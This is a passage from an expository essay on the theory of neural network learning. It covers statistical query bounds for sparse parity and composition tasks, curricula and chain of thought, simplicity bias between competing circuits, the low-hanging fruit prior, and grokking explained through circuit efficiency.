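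2. One query can therefore have a noticeable correlation with only a few parities. The squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the correlations can be larger than τ.
3. If the true parity is not one of those few, its correlation with the query is within the tolerance of zero. The learner may then receive the same answer as it would for any other remaining candidate, so the query rules out at most 1/τ² sets.
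4. After *T* queries, the learner has ruled out at most *T*/τ² sets. To find the right one, it needs *T*/τ² to be about as large as the number of candidates, which grows like *n*ᵏ for a fixed *k*.

With *n* = 50, *k* = 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 10 billion sets, so the learner needs about a million queries. With *k* = 3, the same calculation gives only two queries, which is too few to be informative. A network makes one query per weight at every step, so a network with 100,000 weights could in principle make a million queries in ten steps. The bound sets a minimum on total computation, which a large network with large batches might complete in few steps.

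Goel and colleagues emphasise that bounds of this kind depend on the learning algorithm, not the architecture. The bounds apply to every polynomial-size network that learns from averages of limited precision.

Similar bounds exist for functions other than parity. Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove one for a family of polynomials of degree *k*, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. About *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to identify the right polynomial, but learning it takes *n*^Ω(*k*) queries, or at least *n* to the power of some constant times *k*. They also show that gradient descent comes close to this limit and learns the low-degree parts of a function before the high-degree parts. Goel and colleagues' main result is a bound for learning functions that are themselves small networks with one hidden layer. Learning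 networks with *m* hidden units by gradient descent on squared error takes *n*^Ω(log *m*) queries, which grows faster than any polynomial as *n* and *m* increase together.

The bound for sparse parity does not apply in several situations:

- Some algorithms use individual examples. If the labels contain no errors, each example is a linear equation about which bits belong to the set, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations in polynomial time. This fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that no algorithm can then avoid a cost of *n*^Ω(*k*).
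- Training on one example at a time does not use averages, so it falls outside the model. Goel and colleagues note that, in theory, this kind of training can imitate any polynomial-time learning method. An unconditional lower bound for it would prove that P ≠ NP, one of the main open problems in computer science.
- Gradient descent can learn parities if its gradients are precise enough and the network has a very particular design.
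- The inputs may not be uniform. If each bit is 1 with a probability of 75 per cent, the parity of three bits is odd 62.5 per cent of the time when a chosen bit is 1, and 37.5 per cent of the time when it is 0. Training could then find the bits one at a time. With ten chosen bits, the difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 0.2.
- The set may not be unknown. The bound covers a whole family of parities, and a learner that happened to start with the right set would not need to search.

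### Sparse parity in trained networks

Barak and colleagues also measured how close ordinary training came to this limit. They used inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two, three or four chosen bits, and tried 15 network configurations with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which 5 or more of 25 runs solved the task within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly like *n* to the power of a constant times *k*, as the bound would suggest.

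In most of these runs, the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that training is a random search that eventually gets lucky. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one, yet none of a million training runs succeeded early. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, not on the order of the examples. Widening the network also helped less than it would have helped a random search, which could use the extra units to test more sets at once.

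Their explanation is that, from the start of training, the gradient contains a weak signal about which bits are in the right set. For a single ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on every bit and a loss that rewards agreement with the label, the gradient for each weight is half the correlation between a parity and the majority function. The majority function gives the more common value among the bits. For a chosen bit, the parity covers the other *k* − 1 chosen bits, while for any other bit, it covers that bit and all *k* chosen ones. The majority function correlates more strongly with parities over fewer bits, so the chosen bits have larger gradients.

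For *n* = 51 and *k* = 4, Barak and colleagues' formula gives gradients of about 0.0011 for the chosen bits and 0.00007 for the others, ignoring the signs. Averaging over 10 million examples reduces the sampling error to about 0.0002, which is small enough to tell the two apart. Training therefore makes progress while the loss is flat, and Barak and colleagues could see this by measuring how far the weights had moved from their initial values. But the signal that guides training weakens rapidly as *k* increases, so the number of examples required grows roughly like *n* to the power of *k* − 1.

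The experiments tested at most four chosen bits in this range of inputs. On larger inputs, the number of steps began to grow faster than the original power law predicted. The results are therefore good evidence that networks can learn small sparse parities in roughly the expected number of steps, but extrapolating from them to much larger tasks would be risky.

### Composing many steps

A sparse parity needs only a shallow circuit, but more recent work has found a similar gap for a task that is thought to need a deeper transformer. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study *k*-fold composition, in which a model has to follow a chain of links. Half of the links are in the prompt, and the model has to have learned the others. For example, a prompt might say that John plays quarterback and that the football game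 is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model also has to know that a quarterback plays football.

In the formal version, each link is a permutation, which maps each of *N* items to one of those items, with no two mapped to the same one. The prompt contains *k* random permutations, σ₁ to σₖ, and the model has to learn *k* hidden ones, π₁ to πₖ, which stay the same in every example. Starting from an item *x*, it applies π₁, σ₁, π₂, σ₂ and so on, and outputs the final item.

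Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that does this perfectly with log₂ *k* + 1 layers when *k* is a power of two, so five layers are enough for *k* = 16. The first layer combines each hidden permutation with the prompt permutation that follows it. Each later layer joins neighbouring stretches, doubling their length, much like the associative algorithm for tracking shuffles.

About *Nk* examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations. But Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical query learner needs either *N*^Ω(*k*) queries or a tolerance so small that estimating the averages would take *N*^Ω(*k*) examples. The number of queries or examples needed therefore grows exponentially with *k*, although the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of *k*.

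We can see why by calculating how well a partly correct solution performs. Suppose a model has three of five items right in every hidden permutation. Random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy.

| *k* | Accuracy of the partly correct model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 16 | 20.001% |

For *k* = 16, the model gets most of the links right, but its accuracy is almost the same as random guessing. Improving one permutation would hardly change the loss while the other 15 are only partly correct. If those 15 were perfect, the same partly correct permutation would give an accuracy of 60 per cent and gradient descent would have a clear signal, so most of the difficulty is in getting started.

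### Easier examples and intermediate steps

The table also suggests a remedy, which is to include examples with smaller values of *k*. Wang and colleagues prove that a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty, reduces the cost from exponential to polynomial. Their examples can start at any point in the chain, so training covers all the hidden permutations from the beginning:

1. The model first learns from examples with a single hidden permutation and a single permutation from the prompt. Averaged over many random prompts, the gradient points the first layer's attention to the correct items.
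2. It then trains on chains twice as long. The first layer already handles the shorter stretches, so the second layer only has to learn to join them.
3. The chains keep doubling, with one new layer learned at each stage, until they reach length *k*.

The proof requires a number of examples proportional to *k*⁴*N*⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number is large even for modest tasks, but it grows only polynomially.

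Training on all the lengths at once also works. Each layer's gradient is close to zero until the previous layer produces a useful output, so the layers still learn in order. This may be closer to how language models learn, since their training data mixes easy and hard examples.

Wang and colleagues tested the curriculum on 16-fold composition and the mixture on 8-fold composition, and the models learned both tasks perfectly. These models followed the proof's assumptions, including value matrices set in advance to the pattern the solution needs. In a more realistic test, a standard transformer had to learn all its weights. It learned 4-fold composition from 100,000 examples of 1-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold composition, but failed when all the examples were 4-fold.

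In *Easing Optimization Paths*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) found that training on one task can also help a model learn another by creating a part of the circuit that both need. They gave a one-layer transformer sequences of 12 numbers from 0 to 3 and trained it to add the first five, modulo 4. With 2,048 training examples, the model memorised the answers and failed on new sequences. But when the model was first trained on the same task with only 0s and 1s, where the answer is the parity of five bits, it later learned to add the larger numbers correctly.

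Odonnat and colleagues found that in a model trained on the parity task, the attention layer counted the 1s among the five bits, and the rest of the model then converted the count into a parity. A model that starts with this counting circuit needs to change much less to add larger numbers. Similarly, in the example of the count and parity circuits, a network that has the three hidden units can switch from one function to the other by changing the sign of a single readout weight.

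Odonnat and colleagues also moved the weights in a straight line from those of the memorising model to those of the generalising one, and the loss rose steeply in between. They suggest this barrier explains why the memorising model stayed stuck. The barrier is weak evidence for this, because training need not follow a straight line, and such barriers can also separate networks that use the same algorithm with their neurons in a different order.

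Researchers can also train a model to write down intermediate results instead of adding easier examples. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer trained this way can learn a sparse parity in a single gradient update, provided that the loss includes the intermediate parities and the model receives the correct earlier results at each step during training. If the model has to rely on its own earlier results, it still learns efficiently with additional data for checking the intermediate steps. Without supervision of these steps, gradient-based training needs many updates.

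Intermediate results can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a search has to check. Suppose the model has to find ten bits out of 50, and the training data includes the parity of the first two chosen bits, then of the first three, and so on. The first step has 1,225 possible pairs. Each later step adds one bit, with at most 48 candidates. In total, a search would have to check at most 1,581 possibilities, compared with about 10 billion without the intermediate results.

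Intermediate labels don't make the original problem any easier, because whoever writes them must already know which bits matter and so has done the search on the model's behalf. Curricula similarly require someone to supply correct answers for the shorter chains, which a learner with only 16-fold examples would need a lot of computation to work out.

### When every bit matters

Transformers also have difficulty with full parity, in which the answer depends on all *n* bits. The statistical query argument cannot explain this, because there is only one possible set of bits to find. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proposes that the difficulty comes from how precisely the weights have to be set.

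Their theory uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all inputs. It is *n* for full parity, *k* for sparse parity, and roughly proportional to the square root of *n* for the majority function. They compare this with the sharpness of a solution, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. For outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that

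sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / *n* − a small term

in the limit of very long inputs. The small term shrinks exponentially as the model gets wider. For full parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs 0. So even a tiny change to the weights ruins the solution once the inputs are long enough. For sparse parity with a fixed *k*, average sensitivity divided by *n* approaches zero, so the theorem does not predict a sharp solution.

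An attention head that averages over *n* positions changes its output by only about 1/*n* when one bit changes. To give the opposite answer, the model has to amplify this small difference with large weights or with LayerNorm, which can divide by a very small number. But this also amplifies any small error in the weights.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on full parity, majority and two simpler functions, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and increased little. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends this work by linking Boolean functions of higher degree to larger weight norms and more strongly curved losses.

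However, sharpness is only an indirect measure of how long training needs to find a solution. The theorem describes the region around a solution, not the path that training takes to reach it, and it holds only in the limit of long inputs. Hahn and Rofin's measurements also exclude runs that did not converge. A solution that works only within a tiny range of weights should be difficult for gradient descent to reach, but we can't infer from this how many steps it would take.

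Written intermediate steps also help with full parity, but for a different reason. If the model writes down the parity so far after each bit, each new result depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the input is. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness remained low with this method even for inputs of about 300 bits.

The disadvantage is that the model has to write more as the input gets longer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of written steps for full parity must grow at least in proportion to the input length, for idealised transformers whose heads each attend to a single position. If the number of steps grew more slowly, it would be possible to determine the answer by fixing some of the input bits and leaving many free.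 This cannot happen with parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

In experiments with inputs of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that ordinary transformers still succeeded when they wrote down only about every third parity, but not when they skipped many more. Replacing the parities with rows of dots helped much less, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of writing down parities.

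### One bound for every circuit

The statistical query bounds depend on the family of functions and the distribution of the data, and the proofs assume nothing about how a network computes the answer. Any circuit that computes a sparse parity reveals which bits matter, because flipping one of those bits changes the output and flipping any other bit doesn't. If training could find any such circuit in less time than the bound allows, even a circuit nobody has thought of, it would also identify those bits and violate the bound. The bound is therefore a minimum training time for the easiest circuit, and others may take longer.

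Hahn and Rofin's result is narrower because it applies only to transformers. Recurrent networks, which process the input one position at a time, learn full parity easily and can apply it to longer inputs. Within its assumptions, though, the result covers every transformer that computes the function, whichever algorithm it uses.

Training needs different amounts of search to find the count and parity circuits because they compute different functions. If two circuits for one task compute the same function on the same data, these lower bounds are the same for both, so any difference in how easily training finds them must have another cause.

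## Comparing two circuits of equal size that solve the same task

Two circuits of equal size can solve the same task even though one is exponentially harder to find. This is trivially true if the harder-to-find circuit may contain useless parts. The claim is more interesting if every part must be useful, and much more difficult to prove if the two circuits must agree on every possible input.

### A circuit with a secret but useless part

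Here is an invented example. A network receives 51 bits and has to output the first one, for which a single wire would be enough. But we can also secretly choose ten of the other 50 bits and build a longer circuit:

1. Compute the parity of the ten secret bits, which takes nine XOR gates.
2. Combine the result with the first bit, using another XOR gate.
3. Combine the result with the same parity again. This cancels the parity and leaves the first bit.

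The circuit has 11 gates whichever ten bits we choose, and there are about 10 billion ways to choose them. If we pick one of these circuits at random, a training run has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing it. More computation doesn't help, because the correct answers are the same whichever bits we choose, so they contain no information about our choice. If we always choose a fifth of the other bits, the number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the length of the input.

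This makes the chosen circuit exponentially hard to find, but only because we required that particular one. A network that has to copy the first bit can use any of the 10 billion circuits, or no gates at all, since all 11 can be removed. An analyst who has the finished circuit can find the secret set by following the wires.

The low-overlap IOI circuits in GPT-2 small raise a similar problem. A new search is very unlikely to return the same 1,158 edges. That doesn't make the task's circuits hard to find if many other selections of edges pass the same test.

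### Circuits that agree on the training data

We can rule out such padding by requiring every gate to be necessary. In another invented example, the input has two blocks of 50 bits. The label is the majority of three unknown bits in the first block and also the parity of five unknown bits in the second. The training data includes only inputs for which the two agree.

If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three bits in the first block, a circuit can compute their majority with four gates:

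majority = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* OR *b*))

The parity of five bits also takes four gates, all of them XOR. Removing any gate from either circuit changes its output. I chose different numbers of bits only to make the sizes equal. With five bits in each block, the majority circuit would be larger but still much easier to find.

Each of the three majority bits matches the label 75 per cent of the time, while the other bits in that block match it 50 per cent of the time. A search can therefore find the three by testing the 50 bits one at a time. In the second block, an incomplete set of parity bits gives no information about the label, so a search for the parity circuit has to consider 2,118,760 sets of five bits.

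The gap widens as the circuits grow. Both kinds of circuit need a number of gates roughly proportional to the number of bits they use, so we can keep their sizes equal. Even in a majority of 101 bits, each bit matches the result 54 per cent of the time, and a few thousand examples are enough to detect this. But if the number of chosen bits grows in proportion to the block length, the statistical query bound for parity grows exponentially, so the parity circuit is exponentially harder to find for a learner that relies on averages of limited precision.

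Even a small circuit can be hard to find in this way. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs can compute every parity. These networks can therefore compute some functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps, even if it can learn most of the others efficiently.

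### How one circuit holds back the other

In the example, training would find the majority circuit first, and little would then push it toward the parity circuit. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied a similar problem with two parities of different sizes instead of a majority and a parity. The label always equals the harder parity, which covers *b* bits. The easier parity covers a separate set of *a* bits and matches the label with probability λ.

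They first compared how strongly the gradient favours the relevant bits over irrelevant ones at the start of training:

advantage of the easier parity's bits = (λ − ½)(ξ₍ₐ₋₁₎ − ξ₍ₐ₊₁₎)

advantage of the harder parity's bits = ½(ξ₍b₋₁₎ − ξ₍b₊₁₎)

Here ξⱼ is the correlation between the majority of all the inputs and the parity of *j* of them, and we can ignore the signs of the results. With 51 inputs, parities of 4 and 10 bits, and λ = 0.9, the easier parity's advantage is about 600 times the harder one's. This ratio grows exponentially with the difference between *a* and *b*.

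Once the network has learned the easier parity, the signal for the harder one becomes weaker still. In classification, an example's pull on the weights is usually proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An untrained model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so every example has a pull of 0.5. A model that relies on the easier parity, with a suitable level of confidence, gives the right answer a probability of λ when the parities agree and 1 − λ when they don't. Its average pull towards the harder parity is then

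λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

This is 4λ(1 − λ) times the original pull. If the two parities always agree, the result is zero. In practice, the model's confidence keeps rising but never reaches 100 per cent, so the signal fades gradually.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by treating learning as data compression. The total description length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus the number needed to describe the labels given the rule. A more complex rule reduces this total only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the rule's description. They found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

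The table applies both calculations to a simple rule and a complex rule that is always right. The complex rule is assumed to take 100 more bits to describe.

| How often the simple rule is right | Remaining pull towards the complex rule | Bits saved per example | Examples needed to save 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 123 |
| 90% | 36% | 0.47 | 213 |
| 99% | 4% | 0.08 | about 1,240 |
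| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.01 | about 8,770 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | No number is enough |

Qiu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained small networks on a continuous supply of new examples and recorded how long each took to learn the harder of two parities. How often the easier parity agreed with the harder one made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the training time rose sharply. The easier parity caused a delay even when it was almost as complex as the harder one. But even when the two agreed on 99 per cent of examples, the networks eventually learned the harder parity perfectly. They could do so because the easier parity gave the wrong answer on the remaining 1 per cent, whereas the majority-and-parity example has no inputs that distinguish the two circuits in this way.

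When parities of 4 and 10 bits agreed 90 per cent of the time, some neurons specialised in the easier 4-bit parity and stayed that way, while others gradually learned the 10-bit one, so the network ended up with two circuits on separate neurons. When the parities agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, the easier circuit faded as the harder one developed.

### Does training ignore the harder circuit completely?

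Experiments with images show that the neglect can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small photographs from CIFAR-10. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so a network could use either half to classify the combined image.

To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each image with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. With the digits replaced, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart, but replacing the photographs made almost no difference. Training an ensemble of networks did not solve the problem. In a related experiment with synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even though it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy and more complex features allowed 100 per cent.

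*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar result with all ten digits, each paired with one of the ten types of photograph. The network relied mainly on the digits, and longer training did not change this. The same training procedure reached about 90 per cent accuracy on the photographs alone, so the network could have learned to recognise them.

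However, a network that ignores the photographs in its answers may still have learned something about them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some such networks respond to the photographs when only the strongest components of their weights, the top ranks, are kept. Judging by the final answers alone can therefore make a circuit seem less learned than it is.

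The training method also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, on data with a simple, imperfect feature and a complex, fully reliable one. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the complex one. The features were staircase functions, which a network can learn one bit at a time, whereas a complex parity has no such intermediate steps for the optimiser to follow.

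Architecture may have a similar influence. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and MLPs on parities of varying size and reliability. The transformers performed better with unreliable labels but worse on complex parities, even with plenty of data. They also had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used different training settings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture.

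The majority and parity circuits therefore show that two circuits can be the same size and agree on all the training data, yet not be equally easy to find. But these two agree only because of how we selected the data. If the two blocks varied independently, the circuits would give different answers half the time.

### Circuits that agree on every input

If two circuits give the same answer for every possible input, statistical query bounds can't show that one is harder to find than the other, because the queries, as Wang and colleagues define them, depend only on the inputs and the correct answers, which are the same for both circuits.

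If a learner can easily find circuit A, and there is an efficient way to turn A into circuit B, then B is also easy to find. A proof that B is exponentially harder to find than A for every learner would therefore need to show that B is hard to construct even when A is known.

Cryptography suggests how this could happen. In the following invented example, *N* is the product of two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The task is to square a number *x* and give the remainder after dividing by *N*. There are two ways to do it:

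- A direct circuit squares *x* and divides the result by *N*.
- A split circuit finds the remainders of *x* for *p* and *q*, squares each one, and takes the remainders again. It then finds the one number below *N* that leaves both of these remainders.

With *p* = 7, *q* = 13 and *x* = 20, the direct circuit computes 20² = 400 and divides by 91, which leaves 36. The split circuit starts with the remainders of 20 when divided by 7 and by 13, which are 6 and 7. It squares them to get 36 and 49, then divides 36 by 7, which leaves 1, and 49 by 13, which leaves 10. The only number below 91 that leaves both remainders is 36. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the two circuits agree for every *x*.

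The circuits are also similar in size. With schoolbook arithmetic, multiplying or dividing full-length numbers takes about four times as much work as multiplying or dividing half-length ones. The direct circuit needs the equivalent of about eight half-length operations, and the split circuit needs about nine. Both use all of their steps to compute the answer.

A learner that knows the general form of the task can quickly find the direct circuit. The difference between *x*² and the correct answer is always a multiple of *N*. For *x* = 20 the difference is 364, and for *x* = 30 it is 819. The largest number that divides both is 91, so the learner can find *N* from these two examples.

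Finding the split circuit requires *p* and *q* as well. Anyone who found it could read the two primes from it and so factor *N*. No known method does this in polynomial time on an ordinary computer when the primes are large, and the security of some widely used encryption depends on factoring being difficult. *N* determines the primes, whereas the ten secret bits in the earlier example were arbitrary.

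This is good evidence that two circuits of similar size can compute the same function even though one is vastly harder to find than the other. It doesn't establish the central claim, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and the best known methods take more than polynomial but less than exponential time. The example also concerns learners in general, and there is no reason to think that gradient descent would learn even the direct circuit for numbers too large to factor.

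### What geometry can distinguish

The closest result for learners that adjust continuous parameters comes from *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025), which studies Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a table of simple rules. The machines it compares all have the same number of symbols and states, and therefore the same number of parameters. Each table entry can have a small probability of being misread, which makes the space of possible programs continuous.

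Two programs may give the same answers without errors but respond differently to small ones. Murfet and Troiani describe this with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby programs work almost as well. They then consider a Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to programs on the basis of the data. For two correct programs with learning coefficients *c*₁ and *c*₂, their formula implies that after *m* examples

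probability near program 1 / probability near program 2 ≈ *m* to the power of (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

ignoring factors that grow more slowly. If the coefficients differ by 1, the ratio after 10,000 examples is about 10,000 to 1. The learner can therefore strongly prefer one of two programs even though both fit the data perfectly.

One example is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. It has 30 parameters, but small changes to them affect its error to second order in only four independent directions. A program that corrects its own errors can also have a lower learning coefficient, so a Bayesian learner may favour a program because it is robust rather than because it is shorter.

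For a fixed pair of programs, the ratio of their probabilities grows only as a power of the number of examples. It could grow exponentially with program size if the difference between the learning coefficients grew in proportion to size, but that would require a suitable family of programs. Even then, a low probability would not by itself establish a long training time, because gradient descent does not sample programs according to their Bayesian probabilities.

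Trained networks do not provide a clear example either. The two algorithms for tracking shuffles compute the same function when carried out exactly, but training regularly found both. It is therefore still an open question whether gradient descent can find one of two fully equivalent circuits exponentially faster than the other.

### The low-hanging fruit prior

One possible reason for such a difference is that some circuits can be learned in parts. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 blog post, develops this idea, using "prior" to mean a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others. It argues that gradient descent favours circuits whose parts each reduce the loss on their own, even when a simpler circuit exists that has to be learned all at once.

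The post illustrates this with a guessing game. If each parameter has only two possible values, the number of combinations to try is:

| Circuit | Total parameters | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts with 10 parameters each, found separately | 20 | 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 |
| One indivisible part with 15 parameters | 15 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |
| One indivisible part with 20 parameters | 20 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |

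The two circuits each have 20 parameters, but finding the indivisible one takes 512 times as many attempts as finding the divisible one. The divisible circuit is even easier to find than the smaller circuit with 15 parameters. As we add more parts of ten parameters, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of parts if we find each part separately, but exponentially if we guess all the parts at once.

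This depends on the searcher being able to tell when the first ten parameters are right. If the loss falls only when all 20 are right, dividing the circuit into two parts doesn't make it easier to find. The argument concerns how a circuit is found as well as what function it computes, so it could in principle apply to two circuits that give the same output on every input.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) makes a similar prediction for ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total. If the best circuit is a sum of smaller ones, the difficulty of learning it could be exponential only in the size of the largest. This is an expectation, and proving it would require showing that gradient descent can escape saddle points, places where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

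Gradient descent differs from guessing in ways that can make a circuit easier or harder to find. It adjusts all the parameters at once, and the gradient gives a direction for each. If the loss is the sum of 20 separate squared errors, all 20 parameters can move towards their correct values together, and training needs far fewer than 2,048 attempts.

Circuits that seem indivisible can also produce a weak signal before they are complete, as in sparse parity. But learning one part of a circuit can slow down learning the next. In the guessing game, the second set of ten parameters always takes up to 1,024 attempts, but in training, the gradient for a second circuit may shrink because the first has already removed most of the error. According to the post itself, how easy a circuit is to learn depends on the shape of the surrounding loss landscape as well as the number of parameters.

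### Digits and patterns

The low-hanging fruit prior predicts that a network will at least partly learn both of two solutions to the same task if they are about equally easy to learn. The post describes an experiment that tests this with images that combine a handwritten digit with a 4 × 4 pattern. The digit and the pattern always have the same label, from 0 to 9, so either is enough to classify the image. Classifying by digit and classifying by pattern each had an effective dimension (roughly, the number of independent directions in the weights that matter) of around 100.

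The network learned both solutions at similar rates. The researchers then changed its weights in a direction that disabled the pattern circuit but preserved the digit circuit. The loss stayed nearly the same on digits alone and rose sharply on patterns alone. When both were present, the loss was about ten times lower than on patterns alone, but still higher than before the change. The network had therefore been using both circuits, and the digit circuit could not fully replace the pattern circuit.

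A calculation in the post shows why the second circuit was still useful. Suppose each circuit recognises 90 per cent of images with certainty and guesses among ten labels for the rest. Its accuracy is 91 per cent, and its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the images that one circuit is uncertain about are independent of those that trouble the other, both are uncertain about only 1 per cent of images, and the combined loss falls to about 0.023.

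This helps explain the contrast with the digits and photographs. A circuit that tells a 0 from a 1 leaves very few errors for a second circuit to correct. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because networks also relied mainly on the digits when there were ten classes. The difference in difficulty between digits and photographs probably matters too. The digits-and-patterns experiment matched the two tasks only approximately and at one size, so it can't show how much harder one circuit can become before training neglects it.

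The researchers also examined how the loss changed as they moved between solutions. They found valleys that sloped down towards a point where both circuits were active, so after learning one circuit, training can keep reducing the loss by learning the other. They had expected flat valleys, where the network could give up one circuit without increasing the loss, and training could stop after learning just one.

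The post's other experiment complicates this account. When a small network learned modular addition, circuits for different frequencies formed over time, but often two or three appeared together. If the network learned easy circuits one by one at random times, such groups should be rare. The circuits may appear together because they are much more useful in combination than alone. The researchers did not analyse the timing statistically, so it is unclear whether the circuits help one another form or happen to be about equally easy to learn.

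## Predicting which of several possible circuits training will produce

When several circuits fit the training data, the finished network does not always use the one that formed first. In grokking, the best-known example, a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then becomes accurate on new ones too after much more training. To predict which circuit a network will end up using, researchers have looked at how fast each circuit forms, how much weight norm it needs, how varied the data is, which seed the run starts from and what the network has already learned.

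### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to competition between two kinds of circuit. A memorising circuit stores the answer to each training example, while a general circuit works the answers out. Both get the training examples right. The networks train with weight decay, so the quantity that training reduces is

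total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a circuit gets every example right, scaling up its logits makes the answers more confident and lowers the prediction error. But larger logits require larger weights, which raise the penalty. A circuit is more efficient if it needs less weight norm to produce logits of a given size. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

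Grokking occurs only if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables represented the circuits and training adjusted only their strengths. When the general table needed half as much norm as the memorising one but learned more slowly, accuracy on new inputs came late. When both learned at the same speed, there was no delay. When the general table needed twice as much norm, its strength never grew.

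The size of the training set affects which circuit is more efficient, because a memorising circuit has to store every additional example and a general circuit does not. In the following invented example, the general circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce a logit of 1, and each memorised example adds 1 to the square of the memorising circuit's norm. With the settings of the simulation, Varma and colleagues' theorem gives the best balance between the two as

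general strength / memorising strength = (memorising norm / general norm)³

| Training examples | Norm of the memorising circuit | Norm of the general circuit | General circuit's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 15 | 30 | 11% |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | 89% |

In the simulation, the memorising table gives confident wrong answers to new inputs, so the network gets them right only if the general table is stronger. In this example, accuracy on new inputs would jump at 900 training examples, although the balance between the circuits changes gradually.

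The exponent of 3 depends on a number κ, defined so that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by *c* multiplies its output by *c* to the power of κ. The exponent is 2κ/(2 − κ), which equals 3 for the value used in the simulation, κ = 1.2. When κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes over completely. In a plain network of ReLU layers, κ is the number of layers.

### Shrinking the training set

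Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible inputs. They trained some networks on random labels, which follow no rule, so that these would have only a memorising circuit. To get networks with only a general circuit, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95 per cent of the logits' size came from the cosine waves that the general algorithm produces. As predicted, the norm needed for a given logit increased with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed the same in the general ones. The norm also varied considerably between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some general ones.

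The theory also predicts that a network will lose its general circuit if the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues took networks that had trained on every possible input and continued training them on a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other inputs fell almost to zero while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect, which they call ungrokking. This threshold didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which fits the theory, because stronger weight decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. They found the same result on most of the other tasks they tried.

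Close to the threshold, the two circuits might end up equally strong and produce partial accuracy. The theory allows this but does not require it. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples ended this way. Others paused at partial accuracy before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55 per cent for 10 million passes through the training data and then rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues suspect that a more efficient general circuit had formed.

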